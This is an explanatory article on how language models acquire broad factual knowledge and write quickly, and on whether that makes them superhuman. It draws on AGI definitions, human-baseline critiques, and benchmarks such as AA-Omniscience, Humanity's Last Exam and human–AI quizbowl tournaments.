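# Superhuman breadth of knowledge and speed in language models

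## How language models come to know so much and write so fast

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The strongest models can discuss drug interactions, contract law, medieval history and computer code in one conversation, do so in dozens of languages, and produce a page of text in seconds. No single person can do all of that, so some people call language models superhuman already, at least in breadth and speed. Others reply that the models have a superhuman memory for text but lack much of the competence that such knowledge would give a person. Judging between these views requires some understanding of how the models learn and write.

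### Learning facts by predicting text

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", which is nine tokens including the full stop. The word "plays" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

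Training starts with a network whose weights (also called parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output) hold nothing useful. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It does this trillions of times. Developers call this stage pre-training, and a model gets most of its knowledge from it, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six models that a university in Abu Dhabi released along with their training data and code.

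Learning to predict the next token teaches a network facts because many tokens are hard to predict without them. Grammar alone suggests that "The capital of Wales is" will probably continue with a name, but predicting "Cardiff" requires the fact. A network that has stored the link between Wales and Cardiff makes smaller errors than one that has not, and training keeps whatever reduces errors. Training favors storing the usual dose of a drug or the correct use of a programming command for the same reason.

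The facts that collect in the weights this way are the model's parametric knowledge, which it can state without searching or consulting documents. No one enters these facts individually, and researchers are still working out where they are stored. They appear to sit mainly in one type of layer, the multilayer perceptron, according to research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), and models with more weights recall more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) traces the idea of a language model as an implicit knowledge base back to 2019, and cites estimates that each weight stores two to four bits. Today's largest models have trillions of weights. Kimi (2026), the developer of Kimi K3, says that model has 2.8 trillion and describes it as the first model with openly released weights to reach that size.

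Training encodes facts that appear often in the training text strongly and rare ones weakly, as *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) explains. A model can also lose facts it has learned. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a small model through pre-training and found that it kept gaining some facts and losing others, with the largest share of the gains in the last 20,000 steps. Even a fact stored in the weights may not come out when someone asks for it, a problem that *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) treats as central. One of the studies in *The Future of Facts* found that further training on statements of the form "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A, whereas a person who has learned that Cardiff is the capital of Wales can normally also name Cardiff when asked for the capital of Wales.

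One network covers medicine, law and programming because its developers train it on all of them together. *K2-Horizon* lists sources that include Wikipedia, court records, patents, biomedical articles, philosophy papers, proceedings of the European Parliament, old books and programmers' question-and-answer sites, along with several very large web crawls. Source code made up about 13 percent of the mixture from which the team derived its final recipe. The training procedure is the same for every subject, and a badly predicted legal citation and a badly predicted line of code both lead to adjustments in the same set of weights. A doctor needs years of study to learn law as well, while a developer can add law to a model by including legal texts in the training data and, at some point, adding weights to store what they contain.

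Models learn languages the same way, though their training data contains very little of some. The K2 Team added separate collections of text in 17 languages, and Welsh is not among the languages it used to train its tokenizer. Some Welsh may still pass the filters on the general web crawls, and the tokenizer can encode any text byte by byte, though this takes more tokens. A model can therefore learn some of a language that its developers didn't plan for. *DeepSeek-V4*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2026), describes deliberately building a larger multilingual corpus to capture little-known facts from different cultures. How good a model's Welsh is depends a good deal on such choices.

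### Twenty thousand lifetimes of reading

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download, was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is equivalent to about 24.75 trillion English words.

For the human side, Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and arrived at an average of 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. Most adults fall between 175 and 300. (The figure of 300 that textbooks often give as normal is too high, on this analysis.) Suppose that someone reads at the average rate for four hours a day, every day of the year, for 60 years:

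238 words × 60 minutes × 4 hours × 365 days × 60 years ≈ 1.25 billion words

This very diligent reader would need about 20,000 lifetimes of reading to get through the model's training text (24.75 trillion divided by 1.25 billion).

The gap remains large under more generous assumptions about the reader. Someone who read 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through 8.4 billion words, and would still need about 3,000 such lives. That rate also leaves ample room for everything a person hears, since audiobooks run at only 140 to 180 words a minute. The conversion from tokens to words is approximate. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a range of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens, which puts the first estimate between 16,000 and 21,000 lifetimes. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer, which differs between developers. The 12.5 trillion tokens of *Motif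 3* (2026) would be more than 15 trillion with the tokenizers its developers compared with their own. Some recent models train on far less text than DeepSeek's. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a corpus of about 8.2 trillion tokens, or roughly 5,000 lifetimes.

A more serious worry is that much of this text is unlike the text in a library. It includes computer code, mathematics and languages other than English, for which the three-quarters rule fails, and web pages repeat one another. A growing share of the text is synthetic, meaning other models wrote it. *K2-Horizon* reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the 22-trillion-token corpus used for most of its models. Without the synthetic text, some 7,000 lifetimes of reading would remain.

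Language models know so much largely because they have been trained on vastly more text than anyone could read. However, they learn much less from each page than people do. People learn to talk, reason and practise medicine from a tiny fraction of this material, helped by teachers and by experience of the world, whereas a model may hardly retain a fact that appeared only a few times in its training text.

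### Writing one token at a time

A trained model writes by predicting the next token, as it did in training. The tokenizer splits the user's question into tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually among the most probable. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The model doesn't look anything up as it writes. It uses the same arithmetic for a sentence about kidney disease as for one about Welsh grammar, and writes both at about the same speed.

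That is much of the reason the text comes so fast, and developers also try to reduce the computation each step takes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, because a routing rule selects a few blocks of weights each time. Engineers call these blocks "experts", though there is no reason to think that each one specializes in a field such as medicine or law. The K2 Team also built an add-on that speeds up the writing by as much as 2.2 times without reducing its quality.

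The network computes probabilities for the next token whether or not its weights hold the relevant fact, so it can produce a made-up date as smoothly as a correct one. Stating a falsehood as fact when the model should have said that it did not know is usually called hallucination. Developers try to train this behavior away, and *K2-Horizon* describes rewarding a model for abstaining.

Most current models can also generate intermediate text, made up of reasoning tokens, before they answer. In this text, a model can break a problem into steps, try an approach and drop it again. This makes answers better but somewhat slower. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one setting that answers at once, a slower one that reasons first, and a third that pushes the reasoning as far as it will go. The user may see little of this reasoning. OpenAI notes that its reasoning tokens do not appear in the answer but count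 and are billed as output, so a two-line reply can have a lot of unseen text behind it.

Reasoning for longer does not seem to be much of a substitute for knowledge. DeepSeek trained a smaller model, V4-Flash, on nearly as much text as V4-Pro (32 trillion tokens against 33 trillion) but with less than a fifth of the weights. In the company's own tests, the smaller model did worse on questions of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its size. When allowed to reason for longer, it did about as well as the larger one on reasoning tasks. This is only one pair of models from one company, but it suggests that knowledge and reasoning ability can vary fairly independently, and that longer reasoning helps much more with reasoning tasks than with questions of knowledge.

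A language model can search for facts that its weights lack, including facts that were never in its training text, such as this morning's news. The model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues writing with those results available. DeepSeek's models have a special token for deciding whether a question needs a web search. The K2 Team trained a separate copy of its largest model on search tasks, then merged that copy's weights with those of copies trained for other work. A model that uses search is no longer answering closed-book, that is, without reference material, so it would be unfair to compare its answers with those of a person working from memory.

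### Capability or recall

Admirers of language models claim that the models hold facts from more fields, handle more languages, and produce text faster than any single person. Few people who have used a recent model would deny that each claim is at least partly true, but people disagree about what the three advantages mean when taken together.

On one view, breadth of knowledge and speed count fully as capabilities. We license doctors and lawyers partly on what they know, and we would consider a person a prodigy if they could answer competently across every profession, in dozens of languages and within seconds. Breadth is also useful in itself, because real problems often span several professions. A question about an injury at work, for example, may involve medicine, employment law and insurance. On this view, it would be strange to deny that these abilities are superhuman merely because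 a machine has them.

The sceptics answer that the comparison with a prodigy misleads us. When a person knows a great deal of medicine, we infer, usually rightly, that they can treat patients, because people seldom learn that much medicine without understanding and practising it. A model learned its medicine from text that would take a person thousands of lifetimes to read. It may or may not understand what it learned, but the amount it can recite is much weaker evidence of understanding than it would be in a person. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the store of what someone has learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something new. Sceptics suspect that having so much of the first makes models seem better at the second than they are.

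The way models are trained does not settle this disagreement. The sceptics are right that prediction rewards a network for storing text, and that a network can store text without being able to use it. But it is also too hasty to conclude that models only recall, because training text contains methods as well as facts. Developers now add methods in bulk. The K2 Team's corpus, for example, includes reasoning written out for about 250 million mathematics problems. A model that has learned from these has at least some procedures as well as facts. Experiments are needed to show how far those procedures carry over to tasks unlike those in the training data. Models also clearly write quickly, but the open question is how often they produce finished work.

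Discussions of the future of AI commonly assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, will come before systems that surpass them. If language models' breadth and speed are genuine capabilities, that order is already wrong, because some superhuman AI exists before AGI. A system that later caught up with people on everything else would then already surpass them in breadth and speed. If breadth and speed are mostly recall, calling today's models superhuman encourages people to trust them with work the models cannot do.

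## What "superhuman" means and which humans are compared

Whether a language model counts as superhuman depends heavily on which people it has to outperform, and those who use the word often don't specify. The claim that a model knows more fields and writes faster than any single person compares it with individuals, but people can also draw on each other's knowledge. A patient, for example, rarely depends on one person, because a family doctor refers cases beyond their expertise to a specialist.

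A model's comparison class is the group of humans we measure it against. The average adult is the easiest to beat. Most adults know almost no pharmacology, for example, so a model can know more than they do without knowing much. An expert in the field is much harder to beat. The best single person across all fields might be a polymath or a quiz champion, who knows a good deal about many subjects but probably less about each than its specialists do. A composite expert would have a specialist's knowledge of every field. No such person exists, but a panel with one specialist per field comes close. An organization such as a hospital has further advantages because its members divide up the work, check one another, and share records and equipment.

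### An example with fifty fields

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that a closed-book test covers 50 fields, with the same number of questions on each. An expert answers 80 percent of the questions in their own field and 15 percent in each of the other 49, where they do no better than an average adult. The expert's overall score is:

(80 + 49 × 15) ÷ 50 = 16.3 percent

A career in one field has raised the total by 1.3 points. Suppose also that in every field, the best all-round person alive scores 40 percent and a model scores 60 percent.

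| Who takes the test | Best field | Average over 50 fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 15% | 15% |
| Expert in one field | 80% | 16.3% |
| Best all-round person | 40% | 40% |
| Model | 60% | 60% |
| Panel of 50 experts, each answering in their own field | 80% | 80% |

The model scores higher overall than any individual, but lower than the specialist in each of the 50 fields and lower than the panel. Two people could therefore agree on every score while one calls the model superhuman and the other calls it second-rate.

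Beating individuals on total score is also easier than it sounds. A person would have to be an expert in 35 of the 50 fields to overtake the model's total, which is more than anyone has time to master. If we leave out the all-round person, a model could beat every expert's total by scoring 17 percent in each field, too low to be useful in any of them.

Much of this depends on giving every field equal weight, whereas people mostly ask tax lawyers about tax. If 90 percent of an expert's questions are in the expert's own field, the expert answers 73.5 percent of all the questions correctly and beats the model. The expert stays ahead as long as at least 70 percent of the questions are in that field.

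The model has an advantage over a single expert on questions that span several fields. In the earlier case of an injury at work, suppose that good advice requires correct answers in medicine, employment law and insurance, and that the chance of getting each right is independent of the others. The model gets all three right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), compared with 1.8 percent for a lone expert in one of the three fields (0.8 × 0.15 × 0.15) and 51.2 percent for the panel. The model is twelve times as likely as the lone expert to give good advice, but it still gives bad advice nearly four times out of five.

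### Where published definitions set the bar

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a system does a task, called performance, from how wide a range of tasks it does that well, called generality. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms 100 percent of humans. On this scale, AlphaFold is superhuman at one task, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. A system that outperformed everyone over a wide range of tasks would be a superintelligence.

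The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. On this scale, if most specialists score close to 80 percent, the invented model doesn't reach "Competent" in any field. But if we treat the whole 50-field test as one task, the model outperforms every person who could sit it. The rating therefore depends on how finely we divide the tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks should count and how many of them a system must pass.

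Morris and colleagues reject the idea that breadth is enough for AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued that the models of 2023 were already AGI, partly because they could discuss many topics in several languages. Morris and colleagues reply that a model whose code or mathematics isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough at those tasks for its generality to count. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues' scheme for treating generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), sets out several levels of generality, which could distinguish a model that covers 20 fields from one that covers 50.

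A later framework from Google DeepMind, which Morris also co-wrote, uses a comparison group that is much easier to beat. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Against such a sample, the invented model would come close to the top in every field. This sample suits their purpose of measuring faculties that nearly everyone has, such as attention and reasoning, but it would make little sense for pharmacology. They also warn that even a good sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so it is very hard to show by sampling that a model outperforms 100 percent of humans. This is easier to show in chess, because tournaments have already found the best players.

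Other authors set a different threshold for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the term for a system about as intelligent as the median human, and predicts that the first such system will be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are in many respects. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI as something close to a composite expert who also speaks 100 languages and never tires. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that even humans are not general intelligences.

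### Measuring against one well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper specifies that this means one such adult, not the combined knowledge of all of them. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory, and gives each 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

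GPT-5 got 9 of the 10 points for General Knowledge, losing one on culture. The questions cover what most well-educated people have at least encountered, such as the aims of the Congress of Vienna or the meaning of a positive externality. The scale measures whether a model has an educated person's general knowledge, so a model that also knew every rare disease and every medieval charter could not score more than 10.

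Both models scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, which is surprising because people who call language models superhuman usually mention their speed. Each of the ten speed tests is worth one point, and a model that reads a hundred times faster than a person gets the same point as one that reads at an educated adult's pace. The models passed reading, writing and simple arithmetic but got nothing for the rest, which include reaction times, comparing images and moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that several of these tests involve images or sound, which GPT-5 processes slowly, and that it often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

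GPT-5 lost the most points in long-term memory storage, where it scored zero because it could not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. It also lost all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, along with points for working memory, vision, hearing and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the models of the time were narrower than well-educated people. They are counting kinds of ability rather than subjects, so a model that can discuss both law and kidney disease can still count as narrow.

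The total of 57 matters less than the scores for the individual abilities behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the abilities could reasonably be weighted differently, and that a total can hide a crippling weakness in one of them. The total is also out of date as a measure of the best models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and in August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

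Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, not the number of abilities a person has, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 language models on five benchmarks, though much of this may reflect newer models being better at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among the most recent ones, and a second factor appeared that seems to separate breadth of recall from depth of search. Only four models had complete data for the recent period, so this is at best a hint that how much a model knows has become a poorer guide to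 how well it reasons.

### The argument in *Nature* and the replies

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, argues that we already have machines with general intelligence. It uses the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It argues that no individual meets this standard if "a human" means a composite of everyone's abilities, yet we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence than current models provide. This seems to me a good objection to requiring a machine to match a composite expert before calling it generally intelligent. But beating individuals doesn't necessarily make a machine superhuman in any useful sense, since a model could do that by scoring 17 percent in every field.

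Chen and colleagues also distinguish three tiers of evidence, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarizes. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The commentary places the leading models of early 2026 in the first two tiers. It uses "superhuman" much more loosely than Morris and colleagues do, because a few people, such as Darwin, have made revolutionary breakthroughs.

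Philosophers replied within days, many of them in the comments under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses tasks that need a body as an "anthropocentric bias". Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires transferring knowledge between domains and forming new goals, and thought the commentary dismissed this. Martin Peterson found the commentary convincing. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes it for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", but objects more to the question itself.

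Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from good answers alone. A large enough look-up table could hold a good reply to anything that anyone might type, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we infer intelligence partly because we know that a human brain produced the answer without help. We know that a language model works differently, so Maudlin thinks it reasonable to draw a different conclusion from the same answers. His point is strong when applied to intelligence but weaker when applied to capability, because a table that answered every medical question correctly would be superhuman at that task even if it had no intelligence. The mechanism still matters for predicting how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tested.

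In his reply, Kenny Easwaran takes Turing to treat intelligence as behavior that suits a range of circumstances, which presumably includes being quick enough. Speed would then be part of intelligence. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, but usually far more slowly, and that could make it much less intelligent.

### How human baselines go wrong

People who agree on which humans to compare with a model can still measure those humans' performance badly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The best systems beat the human score on six of them. On most of the tasks, the systems took the full test while the humans answered a sample of 100 questions, which in one case was 3 percent of the test. The workers who supplied the human score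 on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, which probably gave them little incentive to read carefully.

Some of the answer keys were wrong as well. One marked "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. A system trained on similar questions can learn such errors, while a person who reads the question properly loses a point. The human baseline also varied between tasks. For most tasks, the researchers scored the majority vote of several workers, in effect a small panel, but for one they averaged the scores of individuals.

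Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the systems were superhuman or that humans were still better. Those systems are now obsolete, so we can infer little from this about today's models, but underpaying the human participants would make a comparison just as unreliable now. Declerck and colleagues recommend training participants, paying them properly, and publishing who they were, what they earned and how each of them answered. Burnell and colleagues add that people and systems should get the same instructions, answer format and tools, and that the questions should be private. Public questions may appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. On one set of questions, the closed-book accuracy of an older model called BART fell from 76 percent to below 2 percent when neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

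### What a claim should state

Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that "better than the average human" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A claim of superhuman capability should therefore specify the task, including how the questions were chosen and how much each field counts. It should also specify who the humans were and whether the model had to beat their average, the best of them, or all of them working together.

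The comparison also depends on the tools each side has. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, but note that a self-driving car should probably be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids. By the same reasoning, someone with a search engine may be a fairer opponent for a language model than someone working from memory. The model's own setup can matter just as much. GPT-6's scores on the same questions differed by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

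Finally, a claim should state the time allowed and the reliability required. The same article reports that GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80 percent. A model can produce an answer faster than any person and still take longer to produce a reliable one.

For the invented model, a complete claim might be: "On closed-book questions drawn equally from 50 fields, with the same time limit for everyone, the model gets more right overall than any individual, but fewer in each field than a specialist in that field." The result could change if the people were allowed to search, or if most of the questions came from one field.

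## Factual breadth: tests across many fields and matches against quiz experts

The 50-field test in the last section is imaginary, but two real tests come fairly close to it. AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions on 42 topics, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard academic questions from more than a hundred subjects. Models take both tests closed-book, and the best ones now answer more than half of the questions correctly on each. Neither test has a human score. Direct comparisons of people and models come from quizbowl, a team quiz popular at American schools and universities, and from experiments in guessing the next word of a text, but these used much older models.

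### How AA-Omniscience works

In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, which originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The topics fall into six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The firm chose these domains partly because they account for 44 percent of US wages.

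The questions include which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law, how many arteries cross the pelvic brim in adult males to enter the lesser pelvis, and who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology (Carl Ginet). Every answer is short and exact, such as a name, a number or a date.

A program running on GPT-5 wrote these questions from facts in authoritative sources, then reworded or discarded the ones that were ambiguous or depended on a particular source. The question about the Privy Council, for example, began as "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many correct answers. Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. They wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

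The models have no search tool or documents. They are told to give only the answer, and to admit when they don't know, because that is better than being wrong. Another model then puts each answer into one of four classes. For the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the answer counts as not attempted.

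If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and it is the closest of the three to what people usually mean by breadth of knowledge. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, takes away a point for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores zero if it gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. A model that declined every question would also score zero, which in November 2025 would have placed it behind only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. All 36 attempted at least 42 percent of the questions.

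The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. A very knowledgeable model can therefore have a high hallucination rate while giving fairly few false answers, because it misses few questions.

### From 39 to 68 percent in a year

In the first round of tests, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 percent. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it gave false answers to about half of all questions, even though it was instructed to admit when it did not know. Only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

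Among models with openly released weights, larger ones generally had higher accuracy, as one would expect if facts take up room in the weights, but they weren't consistently better at abstaining. General ability did not reliably predict the net score. Llama 3.1 405B does worse than newer models on most tasks but had a higher net score than several of them, while some models that were strong at reasoning and coding scored badly.

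Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, all private (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). Artificial Analysis (2026) says it removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. The models' net scores fell by two points on average, so the revised test is slightly harder.

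On this harder version, the highest accuracy at the start of November 2026 was 68 percent, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11 percent. From the published figures we can work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | False | Partly correct or not attempted | Net score |
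|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025, original test) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025, original test) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026, revised test) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026, revised test) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon but gives more than four times as many false answers. Fable 5.1 is ahead on recall alone, but someone who had to rely on the answers without checking them would probably prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

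Two newer models have since moved ahead on accuracy. Artificial Analysis' article on the GPT-6.2 models (November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. It doesn't give their exact scores, but both presumably got at least Fable 5.1's 68 percent. Astra's hallucination rate is 59 percent. If Astra's accuracy is 68 percent, it gives about 19 false answers per 100 questions, for a net score of about 49.

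I would not read 68 percent as the share of expert knowledge that a model has. The firm chose questions partly because they were difficult for models, so the models would probably do better on facts picked at random from the same sources. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources are American or British, so a model's accuracy on Indonesian tax law could be much lower. Jackson and colleagues add that questions written by GPT-5 may favor models from the same family.

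Language models recall many more obscure facts than they did a year ago, across a wide range of professions. The best accuracy on the test rose by 29 points over the year, even though the test became harder and its questions were not public.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam require a good deal of reasoning as well as knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI put the exam together (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions and competed for a prize pool of $500,000. The prizes were $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

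Contributors first had to submit each question to several leading models, and the organizers rejected questions the models could answer. About 13,000 questions passed this test out of more than 70,000 attempts. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then helped refine them and choose the final 2,500. One question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Another asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require an exact answer. About 14 percent include an image.

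The organizers also tried to exclude questions that people could simply look up. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they looked for questions that a model got wrong from memory but right with a search tool, checked these by hand, and removed the ones that were easy to find on the web.

The first scores were very low, with GPT-4o at 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1 percent and DeepSeek R1 at 8.5 percent. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, since they had thrown out the questions that models could answer. The models were also badly overconfident, often rating wrong answers as nearly certain. GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, reached 25.3 percent. By late November 2026, the highest score on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8 percent.

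The climb from 2.7 percent probably exaggerates how much models have improved, because the organizers chose questions that GPT-4o had failed, which lowered its score. The questions have also been on the internet since early 2025, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. On the other hand, some of the official answers are wrong, which lowers the score of a model that answers those questions correctly. FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that about 30 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The Center for AI Safety has been correcting the set since then, and in September 2026 it also replaced some of the easier questions with harder ones.

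HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions, half of which mainly test knowledge and half reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 68 percent correctly in October 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 64 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places on this test too, so both presumably scored at least 68 percent.

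Opus 5.5 scored 78 percent on the reasoning half of the test but only 58 percent on the knowledge half, and GPT-6 Astra scored 78 and 50. We might expect the opposite if models had a superhuman memory and little else. The scores are therefore some evidence that models do more than recall, but not strong evidence, because the knowledge questions may just be harder. Without human scores on both halves, we can't tell whether 58 percent on knowledge is more or less impressive than 78 percent on reasoning.

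It would help to know how specialists score on the knowledge half. Recalling who wrote an obscure charter is very different from proving a theorem, and people vary widely in how many obscure facts they can recall without notes. A specialist may know which book to open and still fail a closed-book question.

### Quizbowl

Quizbowl is a better test of people than most benchmarks because the players enjoy it, practise for it and have something to lose by answering carelessly. In a "tossup" question, a moderator reads out clues from the most obscure to the easiest, and any player may buzz in to interrupt. Players who know a subject deeply can answer earlier than those who know it slightly, so the game measures how much they know about a subject as well as whether they know the answer. Players must also judge how sure they are, since a wrong answer shuts their team out of the question and may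 lose it points.

Machines have played quizbowl against people for years, and IBM's Watson played against people on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In 2019, a team of quizbowl champions beat a machine by 190 points to 160, a difference of three questions at 10 points per correct tossup. So the best human players were then still slightly ahead, and the machine predated today's large language models.

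*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two 2025 tournaments in which people and language models played on the same teams. The 23 human players averaged about three years of competitive experience, and several had appeared on national game shows. They formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round, the teams took turns picking two AI teammates each from a pool of 16, which they knew only by nicknames such as "Magicarp".

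The most useful comparison comes from the "bonus" questions, which a team earns by answering a tossup correctly. The human players first agreed on an answer without help. They then saw an answer from each of their two AI teammates, with an explanation and a stated confidence level, and gave a final answer. Because the organizers recorded the humans' first answer, we can compare people and models on the same questions.

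The human teams, which had up to three experienced players who could talk to each other, got 42.8 percent of their first answers right. A randomly picked AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time, so the AI teammates were outscoring a small panel rather than an individual. The final joint answer was right 81.7 percent of the time. The agents ran on models that were not especially new, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

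That doesn't quite show that the models knew more than quizbowl players in general, because the writers deliberately made the questions hard for both sides. People tend to have trouble with precise facts and with connecting distant fields, while models of that generation had trouble with indirect references and with reasoning that depends on culture. A different mix of questions could have made either side look better. The teams had also picked their AI teammates from a pool of agents whose accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30 to 80 percent.

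The joint score suggests that people and models had different gaps in their knowledge, since combining them would have gained little if they had known the same things. Some of the improvement may have come from having two AI answers to choose between, but people also contributed. In 5.5 percent of cases, a team reached the correct answer when neither its own first answer nor those of its AI teammates had been right.

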